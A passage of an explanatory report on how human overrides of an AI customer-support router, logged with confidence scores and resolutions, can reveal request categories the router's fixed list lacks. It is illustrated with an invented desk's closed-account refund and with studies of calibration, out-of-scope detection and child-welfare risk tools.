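# Using human overrides to find the categories an AI support router has not learned

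## How support routing works and what counts as an override

A support router is software that assigns each incoming customer support request to a category. The category determines whether an AI assistant answers the customer or the request goes to a particular team. *TeleDoCTR* (2026), a paper on telecommunications faults, defines the task more narrowly as predicting which team is responsible for each ticket (the stored record of one request). A router can be a set of written rules, a trained classifier, or a large language model (LLM) with the list of categories in its instructions.

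Somebody writes the router's list of categories in advance, and customers keep having problems that aren't on it. A missing category is a recurring kind of request that needs its own handling and has no label in the list. Support agents, meaning human support staff, are often the first to run into one, because they open a request and find that it doesn't belong where the router put it. They respond with an override, which is a support agent's replacement or reversal of a decision the AI has made or proposed. The override log records what the AI decided and what the person did instead. A manager can use the log to count the router's mistakes and, with more work, to help identify which categories the list lacks.

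### From arrival to resolution

In an invented example, a support desk's router has 20 categories. A customer writes, "According to your email, my refund went out on the 3rd, but I closed that bank account in the spring."

The router picks "refund status", the label for people asking where their money is. It attaches a confidence score, say 0.94 out of 1, which estimates how likely the label is to be right. At this desk, a score that high lets the assistant reply on its own, so it looks up the payment and tells the customer that the refund left on the 3rd and may take five working days. The reply is accurate but doesn't help her. If she gives up and doesn't write back, the ticket closes and the desk records it as a resolved refund-status request. This is a confident error, a wrong decision with a high confidence score, which the research literature calls an unknown unknown.

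Commercial products follow much the same steps. Zendesk, a support-software company, sells a feature that predicts a ticket's "intent" from the customer's first public comment. It records the prediction and its confidence in separate fields and adds a tag that administrators can use in routing rules. In June 2026 Zendesk began to rename "intent" as "topic" on its screens; both words mean the same as "category" in this report. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) describes the same early choice in Amazon's customer chats, where an LLM picks one intent from a predefined list at the customer's first message. Routing, reply and case resolution can all depend on that choice.

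A single message is weak evidence, and people also write differently to machines. Zhang and Yu had an LLM score customers' messages. Messages to human staff scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to a chatbot, with no significant difference in how informative they were. Style still affected the software somewhat, since adding messages rewritten in several styles to the training data raised accuracy on real chatbot conversations by a relative 2.9%.

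*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, an assistant built for the bank NatWest that questions the customer over several turns before filing the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. In tests with simulated customers built from old call transcripts, the best model classified 30.6% more accurately than the bank's older phone-menu system. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of a much better language model. More questions wouldn't help the customer with the closed account anyway, because she already stated the problem in her first message and the list has no category for it.

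How the software uses a predicted category depends on how much the support desk has automated. Salesforce's *Turn on Einstein Classification Apps* describes three levels of automation. At the lowest level, the support agent sees the three most likely values. Above a confidence threshold that the administrator chooses, the software preselects the best value and the support agent has to confirm it. Above a second, higher threshold, the paid version saves the value without review and triggers any routing rules. GitLab's *Product Category Field* describes a cautious approach in which an LLM tool lists likely categories with percentages, and staff use the list to fill in the field by hand.

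### Why every request lands somewhere

A classifier with a fixed list computes a score for each label and returns the highest, so it cannot return "none of these" unless a designer has built that in. With an LLM, the constraint is usually in the prompt. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), an evaluation of 41 models, used prompts that required "exactly one" label and nothing else, from lists of 7 to 117 labels. A model that follows such a prompt will file the closed-account refund under "refund status" or a less suitable label.

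Uber's list of ticket categories was about as long as any company's. *COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) describes a system for sorting the hundreds of thousands of tickets Uber then received each day into thousands of "contact types", arranged in a tree seven levels deep. The system showed the support agent the three most likely types, and the agent chose. In a production test that randomly assigned agents to work with or without the suggestions, the suggestions cut handling time per ticket by about 10 percent, and customers were no less satisfied.

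COTA is outdated technology, but its accuracy figures illustrate a problem that newer models share. The second version ranked the correct contact type first for 66% of tickets and among the top three for 73%. "Correct" here means the type recorded in Uber's historical data. If no contact type fit a ticket's real problem, the test counted whatever type a support agent had settled for as correct, and the model earned credit for reproducing it. A list of thousands of contact types leaves smaller gaps than a list of 20, but measuring accuracy this way cannot reveal the gaps that remain.

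Long lists of categories also reduce accuracy. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) tested three frontier LLMs on a workplace assistant's catalogue as it grew from 10 specialised software assistants to 110. On vaguely worded requests, the models' F1, a score that reflects both wrong picks and missed ones, fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. Narrowing the catalogue to a shortlist before the model chose recovered 10 or 11 of those points. Choosing among software assistants differs somewhat from sorting support requests, but the result is a reason to be cautious about adding a label for every kind of complaint.

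### What an "Other" label solves

The obvious remedy is an extra label for requests that fit no existing category. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) includes a banking prompt that gives the LLM an "unknown" label for requests that may match none of the listed intents. The model then doesn't have to choose a wrong category, but it still has to recognise that the request doesn't fit. This can be hard because a missing category often closely resembles an existing one. The closed-account message, for example, mentions a refund, a date and a bank account, as any refund-status message might.

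*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) gives an example of this. Its LLM system drafted categories for 3,080 banking queries, then checked the draft against queries it had not yet used. The draft had categories for a forgotten PIN, a blocked PIN and a new PIN, but not for changing a working PIN. Although "none" was an allowed answer, the checking step put "I would like to change my card PIN" into the nearest PIN category, with a confidence of 2 or 3 out of 5. A search then found 40 queries of the same kind, and the system added the category. This is a single example, used to illustrate the paper's method, and the middling scores helped reveal the missing category. The invented desk's router reported a confidence of 0.94, so its score would not prompt the same suspicion.

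The requests that do reach "Other" share only the fact that they fit no listed category. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), on a German voice assistant, uses one prompt to screen out speech that wasn't meant for the assistant, such as background talk, and a second that applies the label "unclear" only to requests too ambiguous, incomplete or noisy to classify. A support desk's "Other" may well hold the equivalents of both, along with clear requests for something the desk has never listed. Only these clear requests point to a missing category, so somebody has to separate them from the rest.

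*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system that monitors live chats between customers of ByteDance's cloud platform and human support staff. When it detects a topic such as system failure, customer complaint or asset loss, it brings in a suitable specialist. Everything else goes into the catch-all category "Others" and is not escalated, so the person already handling the conversation continues with it.

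TickIt analyses a ticket again when new messages arrive, because important details tend to come out late. A ticket in "Others" can therefore be reclassified as a system failure ten minutes later. Liu and colleagues give the example of a complaint that "multiple instances have encountered errors", which can be an emergency if the instances are GPU servers but is often just a few failed retries if they are offline data jobs. From August to December 2024 the system processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012. Each escalation notice has buttons for voting the decision up or down, and specialists voted on 472, with about 81% in favour. ByteDance later trained the model on these votes. A ticket that stays in "Others" produces no notice, so specialists can't vote on it. Reassessment helps when a late detail points to a topic on the list, but if the list has no such topic, "Others" will still be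 the right answer after every new message.

### The forms an override takes

Support agents can override the AI at different points in a request's life:

- Relabelling. The support agent changes the category itself, as Zendesk allows from a panel beside the ticket.
- Reassigning. The support agent sends the request to another team, perhaps without touching the label.
- Rejecting a draft. The support agent throws out the assistant's proposed reply and writes another. The category may have been fine and only the text wrong.
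- Taking over a conversation. The support agent steps into a chat that the assistant was handling.
- Reversing a completed action. The support agent undoes something the AI has already carried out, for instance by reopening a closed ticket or cancelling a credit.

Some cases are borderline. When the assistant itself hands a conversation to a person, nobody has overridden anything yet. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes an LLM customer-service system that passes unresolved conversations to human support, based mainly on company policy and the state of the conversation. Counting every such handover as an override would fill the log with cases in which the software worked as designed. It is also unclear whether a support agent has overridden the software when it ranks three categories and she picks the second. A workable rule is to count a choice from outside the three, or a change to a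 value the software had preselected, as an override and to treat the rest as ordinary selection. Desks could reasonably define overrides differently, but they need to settle on a definition before they compare override rates.

An explicit override occurs when a support agent directly changes the AI's decision and the software records the change. Zendesk publishes instructions for building a report that lists every ticket whose predicted intent an agent changed by hand, with the old value, the new value and the prediction's confidence. It also warns that these changes don't train the model, so they can't improve the router unless someone reads the report.

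Other overrides have to be inferred from what happened later. Salesforce's dashboard compares the top recommendation with the value in the field when the case closes. A mismatch suggests that someone corrected the prediction, but it could also mean that the customer got an answer about a refund and then asked about something else. Transfers between teams are weaker evidence. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that 14.3% of the incidents detected by people were reassigned from one team to another. Some had reached the wrong team, but others moved because the repair depended on another service, and in those cases the first team may have been a reasonable choice. These were engineering incidents, so the percentage doesn't apply to support desks, but support transfers are ambiguous in the same way. A ticket that needs billing and then shipping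 shows the same transfer as one that should never have gone to billing. A desk should therefore count inferred overrides separately from explicit ones.

### A wrong choice or a missing category

Suppose the invented router files "please cancel my order" under "change delivery address". The support agent moves the request to "cancel order", which is on the list, so the router's mistake was choosing the wrong label. The closed-account refund fits none of the 20 labels, so the router would still misfile it even if it got better at choosing among them.

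*Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a map on which similar requests lie close together. The map has four known intents: Uber, Traffic, Weather and Balance. A query halfway between Uber and Traffic is hard to place because it could belong to either intent. Another query lies near the edge of Balance, where the system might accept a request that belongs to none of the four.

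An override log can make a missing category look like an ordinary routing mistake, because the support agent usually chooses from the same list as the router. Suppose the router labels a refund on a closed account "refund status". The agent may change this to "payment problem" because that seems a little closer, and the log then shows a correction from one known category to another. Or she may leave the label alone and message the payments team herself, in which case the category field shows no change. Telling a missing category from a routing mistake requires knowing why the agent stepped in as well as which label she chose. Vendors recognise that category lists can be incomplete. Zendesk (2025), for example, announced a feature that searches an account's past tickets for gaps in its intents and suggests additions.

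### The invented desk's month

The desk receives 100,000 requests in one month. The AI answers 60,000 of them without a support agent seeing them, and these are called unseen decisions. Support agents see the other 40,000. They override 2,000 and leave 38,000 unchanged, and the unchanged ones are called accepted decisions. A request that comes back after an automatic answer and reaches a support agent counts among the 40,000.

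| One month at the invented desk | Requests |
|---|---|
| All requests, in 20 categories | 100,000 |
| Unseen decisions (the AI answers alone) | 60,000 |
| Decisions that support agents see | 40,000 |
| Overrides | 2,000 |
| Accepted decisions | 38,000 |
| Requests in the missing category, "refund to a closed bank account" | 600 |

The override rate is 5% of the decisions somebody saw (2,000 of 40,000) and 2% of all requests. Neither figure is the router's error rate. A support agent may have accepted a decision because it was right, because she was in a hurry, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The log contains nothing about the decisions nobody saw. Checking either group requires a random audit, in which experts review randomly chosen requests, whether or not anyone overrode them.

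The 600 closed-account refunds make up 0.6% of the month's requests, or around 20 a day. The router files all of them under "refund status", and the monthly totals don't show how many a support agent opened.

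## Why overrides can expose errors that confidence scores miss

Searching the router's low-confidence decisions for mistakes would miss most of the closed-account refunds at the invented desk, because the router gives 540 of the 600 a high confidence score and only 60 a low one.

### How a router can be confident and wrong

A classifier usually divides all of the probability among the labels on its list, leaving none for the possibility that the list is incomplete. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), which covers LLMs that learn a sorting task from examples in the prompt, defines confidence as the probability the model gives to the label it picks. A high score therefore means that the chosen label got much more probability than the others, which can happen even if no label on the list fits.

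Many classifiers do this division with a formula called softmax. The classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and its confidence in that label is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over every label on the list. Suppose, at the invented desk, the message about the closed account gets a raw score of 6.4 for "refund status", 3 for "payment problem" and 0 for each of the other 18 labels. The top label contributes about 602 to the sum, "payment problem" about 20 and the rest 18, and 602 out of 640 is 0.94. Now add a label for refunds to closed accounts and give it a raw score of 7. The message hasn't changed, and neither has its raw score for "refund status", but the confidence in "refund status" drops to 0.35. The router was confident because the better label was missing.

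The raw score was high because, in the desk's training data, messages that mention a refund, a date and a bank account were nearly always questions about refund status, so the classifier learned to treat those words as strong evidence. The training data had no example showing that "I closed that bank account" changes the problem. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trace confident errors to this sort of mismatch between the training data and later cases, and they conclude that finding the errors requires input from outside the model.

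Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because calibration is averaged over many kinds of request and can be perfect even if the router gets one small kind wrong every time. A well-calibrated router is right as often as its scores suggest, so 95% of the decisions it scores at 0.95 are correct. If the router were perfectly calibrated and the desk's 80,000 high-confidence decisions had an average score of 0.95, it would still get 4,000 of them wrong, and those could include all 540 high-scoring closed-account refunds.

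### Why checking uncertain cases doesn't find them

Uncertainty sampling selects the cases with the lowest confidence for human review. It is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, since errors are more common among low scores, and the corrected cases help a model separate labels that it confuses. However, it leaves out the errors that a model makes with high confidence. In an example from Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021), a person checks whether a photo shows a cat only if the model is uncertain. A support desk that sends only low-scoring requests to its staff has the same gap. If it also retrains the router on the corrections, the new training data will contain few of the confident errors, and the router will keep making them.

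In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost argue that uncertainty sampling looks "exactly where we don't want to look". They worked with two classifiers that screened web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Hate speech made up less than 0.1% of pages. If a classifier misses 5% of it, a reviewer drawing pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one miss. The researchers instead paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to search the web for pages that the classifiers would get wrong.

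The researchers revised the task and its payments several times. At first workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether the classifier had misclassified a page, so the researchers added an instant display of its result. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then created a separate task for each type of error and made the bonus grow with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. Separate, trusted reviewers judged each page.

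For comparison, reviewers also checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. This sample had far more low-confidence pages, and so more errors, than a random sample would. Even so, the classifier was wrong about hate speech on 9% of the sample's pages, compared with 27% of the pages that paid workers submitted. For adult content, it was wrong on 16% of the sample and more than 25% of the workers' pages. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas in most of the comparison sample's errors it was only narrowly wrong.

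The percentages make the paid workers look somewhat better than they were, because they could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page and drop the ones it had got right, while the reviewers had to count every page in their sample. For finding missing categories, it matters more that the workers' finds had patterns a model could learn. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on those cases alone, it learned to classify them well, which suggests that the cases came from coherent areas the original model had missed. A model trained on one method's finds did poorly on the other's, so the two methods were finding different errors.

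Like the paid workers in *Beat the Machine*, a support agent who overrides a router judges the request independently of the router's score. But she isn't looking for errors or paid extra for finding confident ones, and *Beat the Machine* doesn't address whether support agents find confident errors at a similar rate.

### How much an LLM's confidence is worth

Those classifiers were much simpler than current language models, so an LLM's confidence might be a better guide. Some LLM routers use the probabilities described above. Others prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, which need not come from any calculation over the label list.

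ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier LLMs. They used the Brier score, which takes the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it and averages over all the questions. A wrong answer stated at 0.94 costs 0.88, and the same wrong answer stated at 0.6 costs 0.36. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several scored worse than the benchmark's "calibrated-random" baseline even though their accuracy was reasonable. A desk that picks the most accurate model for its router can't assume that it also has the most trustworthy scores.

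*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was too high on average, most of all on hard tasks, but too low on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, gave more nuanced estimates. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence models gave to their correct answers and to their incorrect ones. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's own. This suggests that a support desk might get a more sceptical assessment of the router's label by presenting it to an LLM as someone else's proposal, but the study used multiple-choice questions, so the idea would need testing on support requests.

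The worst result for confidence scores comes from a very narrow task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to identify an author's age group from written answers. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The models also differed consistently in their average confidence. This matters even if the first finding doesn't carry over to support, because a threshold of 0.9 that suits one model may be far too low for its replacement.

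Only *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* deals with a task close to routing. It describes the usual fault as overconfidence, where substantially fewer than 90% of the predictions with confidence above 0.9 are correct. Confidence scores can still be useful. The router that confuses "cancel order" with "change delivery address" may well give those requests low scores, and a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores will find them. The scores are weakest as evidence that a label fits when every label on the list is wrong for the request.

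### Asking the router whether a request fits

Out-of-scope detection, a more developed form of the "Other" label, is a stronger alternative to the override log than the label itself because it is designed to detect requests that fit none of the router's categories. Researchers often test these methods on CLINC150, a public dataset of short requests to a virtual assistant, with 150 intents and 1,000 test requests that belong to none of them.

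Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave the intent list to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial LLM, and allowed it to answer "out of scope". Haiku caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples, including out-of-scope ones, caught 58.1%. However, the published scores imply that Haiku also wrongly flagged roughly 160 of the 4,500 in-scope requests, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa.

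Löwe and Silcock did slightly better on the same collection with categories their own system had drafted. Their LLM put 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests in the right place and wrongly flagged 96 of the 4,500 others. Some of the apparent mistakes were faults in the benchmark. The benchmark lists "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope although it has a weather intent, and it puts several requests to change the name on a credit card under changing a PIN. Even people carefully compiling a large test collection forced requests into categories that didn't fit, much as support agents do.

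In another experiment, Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two sets of 75 and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on requests from that set and exactly 0% on the second, because it could not output a label it hadn't trained on. The LLM, which needed no training, scored about 94% on both. It could handle the second set because the researchers included those labels in its instructions. At a support desk, nobody has written the missing label yet. Once someone identifies the category, a desk with an LLM router can add it by editing the prompt.

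These tests used tidy public data, and both researchers approached the question as builders. Rodrigues, for example, works for Celabe, which runs a voice-assistant platform. Results on a live assistant's traffic were weaker. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used 6,492 real requests to an assistant that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When they sent every request to an LLM fine-tuned for the task, it caught about 70% of the out-of-scope ones, and only about half of its flags were correct. Without fine-tuning, it caught 40%. The model was Llama 3.1-8B, which is small and old by 2026 standards, so a current one may well do better.

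Their full design saves money by sending only some requests to the LLM. A fast classifier labels each request, and a second calculation measures how poorly the request matches patterns in the training data. If the match is poor, the LLM receives the classifier's three best candidates and either chooses one or labels the request out of scope. This measure differs from the classifier's own confidence and can catch some errors that a confidence threshold would miss. But a request in familiar words, such as the closed-account refund, can still match well. It then keeps the classifier's label and never reaches the LLM.

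Sending every request to a good LLM avoids that problem, but the results still depend on how clearly each label is described. If the description of "refund status" is vague, the LLM can reasonably apply that label to a request about a refund to a closed account. A detector that catches 89% of out-of-scope requests on average may flag nearly all of one missing category and almost none of another that an existing label seems to cover.

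### What people can see that the software can't

Overrides can help only if people notice errors that the software doesn't flag. The most direct evidence comes from child welfare, where a software fault created something close to an experiment.

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate, or "screen in". The tool used public records to estimate the risk that the county would later place a child outside the home and the risk of another call about the same child. It showed workers the highest result for any child in the case as a score from 1 to 20. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. The county later discovered that a glitch had made database queries return incorrect zeros for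 things such as past contacts with public services. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off, and the workers didn't know.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been similar if workers had simply followed the displayed score. The investigations suggested that the workers had good reason for their choices, since more than half of the understated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest in that band.

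Workers were less consistent at catching scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of cases with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. In most other score bands, they treated overstated cases much like correctly scored ones. This may be partly because an extra investigation seems a safer mistake than a missed one, and because dropping a flagged case required a supervisor's signature.

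The 60% and 30% figures are hard to interpret because the glitch didn't affect cases at random. A false zero doesn't change the score of a family whose true count is zero, so the understated cases may have been unusually serious for other reasons too. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalyzed the data in a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, comparing cases with the same corrected score while adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds that a worker would screen in an understated case were still about 1.7 times those for a correctly scored one. Once screened in, an understated case had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened investigation, so these cases were riskier even at the same corrected score. The workers were evidently using information that the score didn't capture. The reanalysis also found hints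 of automation bias where the tool had wrongly shown a mandatory flag, but there were only 41 such cases.

These errors came from faulty inputs, not missing categories. The tool was estimating the right thing from wrong numbers, and the workers could look up the right ones in the county's records. They also knew what the caller had said and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. A support agent is in a similar position if she can see in the payments system that the customer's account is closed. With only the message and the router's label, she has much less information. The Allegheny results show that people can override a machine more often when it is wrong than when it is right, but not what share of misrouted requests a support desk would catch.

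That share probably depends on how experienced the staff are. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had made decisions before the tool arrived. Customer support has many new staff, and agents who have only ever worked with the router may be less able to tell when its label is odd. However, in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with hundreds of child protection workers and found that human oversight of an algorithm can improve both efficiency and equity. They note that people may have information the algorithm lacks.

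Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. In a randomly assigned subset, teams looked up a risk score after discussing the case and reaching a first view. When the score surprised them, they gave three explanations: the tool relied too much on the family's history, gave too much weight to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. In one case they thought the score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying overnight with a new step-parent instead.

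The complaint about context is the closest to a missing category. It identifies a fact that matters to the decision but that the software can't represent, just as the desk has no label for the closed bank account.

But the transcripts also give reasons to be cautious about such remarks. The teams questioned only the scores that conflicted with their own views. Many didn't know which records the tool used, and some wrongly assumed that it included parents' criminal histories. The scores changed only two decisions, and Eiermann and colleagues found no association between score and decision (p = 0.72). If a team keeps its first view whatever the score, it will sometimes be right to disagree and sometimes wrong, and its explanation will sound much the same in both cases. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, with cameras in the room, and didn't test whether the teams'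 objections were correct.

### What 500 reviews would find

Suppose an expert at the invented desk has time to read 500 of the month's requests. She could sample them from the low-confidence requests, the override log, or all requests (a random audit). The expected number of closed-account refunds she finds is 500 times their share of the group she samples from.

The router gave low confidence scores to 20,000 requests, of which 60 (0.3%) were closed-account refunds, so reviewing 500 of those requests would find 1.5 such refunds on average. A random audit of 500 requests would find 3, because closed-account refunds are 0.6% of all requests. The override log has 2,000 entries, of which 120 (6%) are closed-account refunds, so reviewing 500 entries would find 30 on average.

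The difference matters because she can't recognize a recurring kind of request from one example. Thirty refunds with the same complaint would be hard to overlook, but with an average of 1.5 finds, she would have a 22% chance of seeing none and a 56% chance of seeing fewer than two.

These numbers depend entirely on assumptions about the desk, and different assumptions can reverse the result. If the router gave 540 of the 600 refunds a low score, and support agents overrode only 20 because "refund status" seemed close enough, the low-confidence pile would produce 13.5 finds and the override log 5.

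| Invented desk: where the 500 requests come from | Requests in the pile | Refunds in the pile, first case | Expected finds | Refunds in the pile, reversed case | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence requests | 20,000 | 60 | 1.5 | 540 | 13.5 |
| All requests (random audit) | 100,000 | 600 | 3 | 600 | 3 |
| Override log | 2,000 | 120 | 30 | 20 | 5 |

In general, the override log is the better place to look when the missing category makes up a larger share of the overrides than of the low-confidence requests. If $O$ is the number of overrides, $L$ the number of low-confidence requests, and $O_m$ and $L_m$ the numbers in each that belong to the missing category, the condition is

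$$\frac{O_m}{O} > \frac{L_m}{L}$$

At this desk the low-confidence pile is ten times the size of the log, so the log has a higher share of closed-account refunds if it contains more than a tenth as many as the pile. In the first case that threshold is 6, and the log has 120. In the reversed case the threshold is 54 and the log has only 20, so the pile has the higher share. The log can have the higher share even when it misses most of the category, as in the first case, where 480 of the 600 refunds never reach it.

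The same calculation applies to out-of-scope detection. If an LLM checked all 100,000 requests and performed as Löwe and Silcock's did on CLINC150, it would flag about 535 of the closed-account refunds, along with about 2,120 requests that the existing categories cover. Roughly one flag in five would be a closed-account refund, so reviewing 500 flags would find about 100, over three times as many as the override log. But if the LLM classifies these refunds as "refund status", it will flag them no more often than other requests, and 500 reviews would find 3, the same as a random audit.

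The desk can't check the condition in advance because it doesn't yet know the category exists. None of these studies compares override logs with uncertainty sampling or out-of-scope detection on customer support data, so the desk has no published rate to use either. Splitting the reviews is a reasonable hedge. If the expert reviewed 250 tickets from the override log and 250 from the low-confidence pile, she would expect about 16 finds in the first case and 9 in the reversed one. If she took all 500 from the wrong pile, she would expect 1.5 and 5, respectively. A desk that already runs an out-of-scope check could also use some of the 500 reviews on the tickets it flags.

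## What to record when a support agent overrides the router

An expert can find 30 closed-account refunds among 500 overrides only if the log includes each customer's message. Zendesk's report on changed predictions is enough to count how often staff replace one label with another. To tell that no existing label fits, an analyst also needs to know what the support agent saw on screen, why she overrode the router and how the case ended.

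### What the router had to go on

The record should start with the request exactly as it stood when the router decided, along with any account data the router used. A link to the ticket isn't a good substitute, because the ticket will include messages added later. If the customer adds the crucial detail an hour after the decision, an analyst who reads the whole conversation will blame the router for missing information it didn't have.

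The router version has to cover everything that can change a decision: the model, the categories and their descriptions, the confidence thresholds and, for an LLM, the prompt. Without the version, an analyst can't tell whether a run of overrides in March came from a fault fixed in April. And if the desk adds a category mid-month, the analyst will treat requests from before and after the change as though the router had the same categories to choose from.

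The record should also include the router's chosen category, the runners-up and all their scores. If a support agent moves a request to the router's second choice, and the top two scores were 0.48 and 0.45, the router probably confused two similar labels. That explanation is much less likely if she moves it to a label that scored 0.01, but the two corrections look the same without the runners-up. The top score is also the confidence score, which is needed to separate confident errors from the rest. The router version should be recorded with it, since some models give higher scores than others on all requests.

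### What the support agent saw and did

Leaving a prefilled label alone takes less effort than choosing one from several suggestions, so it is weaker evidence that the label was right. The record should therefore include whether the screen offered one label or several, whether it displayed the score, and what customer information the support agent had open. The Allegheny County researchers knew which cases to compare only because they had both the scores that hotline workers saw and the corrected scores.

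The action field records the kind of override (such as relabelling or taking over a conversation), when it happened, and whether the software captured it directly or an analyst inferred it later. A log that covers only label changes will omit every override that leaves the label unchanged.

The last fields record every later transfer until the case closes and what finally solved the customer's problem, because the first click can be a poor guide to the outcome. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. If a doctor accepted the alert, the software put the recommended orders in a basket for the doctor to sign. Doctors signed only 33% of these orders to start an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, and 12% of those to adjust its dose.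 A log that stopped at the first click would have counted many unsigned orders as prescriptions.

Such a log would also have missed the orders that doctors placed elsewhere in the software. With those included, doctors who received the alerts signed orders in line with the recommendation more often than doctors who didn't (49.9% against 34.6%). A support desk can make the same mistake if it looks only at the new label. When a support agent moves a closed-account refund to "payment problem", only the resolution shows that the customer needed the refund reissued to a new account.

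### The closed-account refund as a record

At the example support desk, the customer with the closed account got an automatic answer. Suppose she writes back and a support agent opens the conversation. The completed record could look like this.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Request at decision time | "According to your email, my refund went out on the 3rd, but I closed that bank account in the spring." Received 9 September, 09:12 |
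| Account data the router used | Refund sent 3 September |
| Router version | Router 14, list of 20 categories, automatic replies from 0.90 |
| Chosen category and confidence | Refund status, 0.94 |
| Runners-up | Payment problem, 0.03; every other label below 0.01 |
| What the assistant did | Replied at 09:12 that the refund left on the 3rd and may take five working days |
| What happened before the override | Customer wrote at 10:05: "That account doesn't exist any more." |
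| On the support agent's screen | The label without its score, both messages, the assistant's reply, and a payments page showing that the bank had returned the refund |
| Action | Took over the conversation and pressed "no category fits", 10:21; captured directly |
| Reason | "Refund bounced, account closed. Needs new bank details." |
| Later transfers | To the payments team, 10:24 |
| Final resolution | Payments team checked the new bank details and reissued the refund, 11 September |
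| Support agent | Code 17 |

The customer's second message has its own field because the router made its decision without it. The first message already mentioned the closed account, so the analyst can rule out a late detail as the cause of the misrouting. The score for "payment problem" was low, so the router probably wasn't choosing between two closely scored labels. The resolution also required collecting new bank details, which an ordinary refund-status request doesn't need. The software can fill in most of these fields, but the support agent has to press a button and type one line, and somebody has to describe the resolution.

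### Decisions nobody overrode

The desk should keep the same record, without the override fields, for the month's 38,000 accepted decisions and the 60,000 that no support agent saw. Otherwise it can't interpret a change in the number of overrides. Suppose the desk automates more of its work, so that support agents see 20,000 requests the next month instead of 40,000, and overrides fall from 2,000 to 1,000. That drop doesn't show that the router has improved, because support agents are still overriding 5% of the decisions they see.

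Most of the closed-account refunds are also missing from the override log. Once somebody has recognised the category, the desk can search for the other 480 only if it has kept the text of every request, not just the overrides. It also needs the full set to draw a random sample for audit from all 100,000 requests.

The software has to log whether anybody opened the request, so that accepted decisions can be distinguished from unseen ones. If a ticket sits unread until it closes automatically, nobody has accepted the router's decision. The software should also keep recording after an agent accepts a decision, because some acceptances are mistakes. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seemed to have ordered a drug through the alert by accident. One was discovered when a patient noticed a medicine on the visit summary that they had never taken. At a support desk, a reopened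 ticket or a second message about the same problem can be similar evidence of a mistake.

### Menus, free text and a "no category fits" button

The reason for an override has to come from a person, and people often don't give one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, between June 2015 and December 2017. Rule-based software produced the alerts, most often because a new order appeared to duplicate a drug. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them, and each time they had to choose a reason from a menu.

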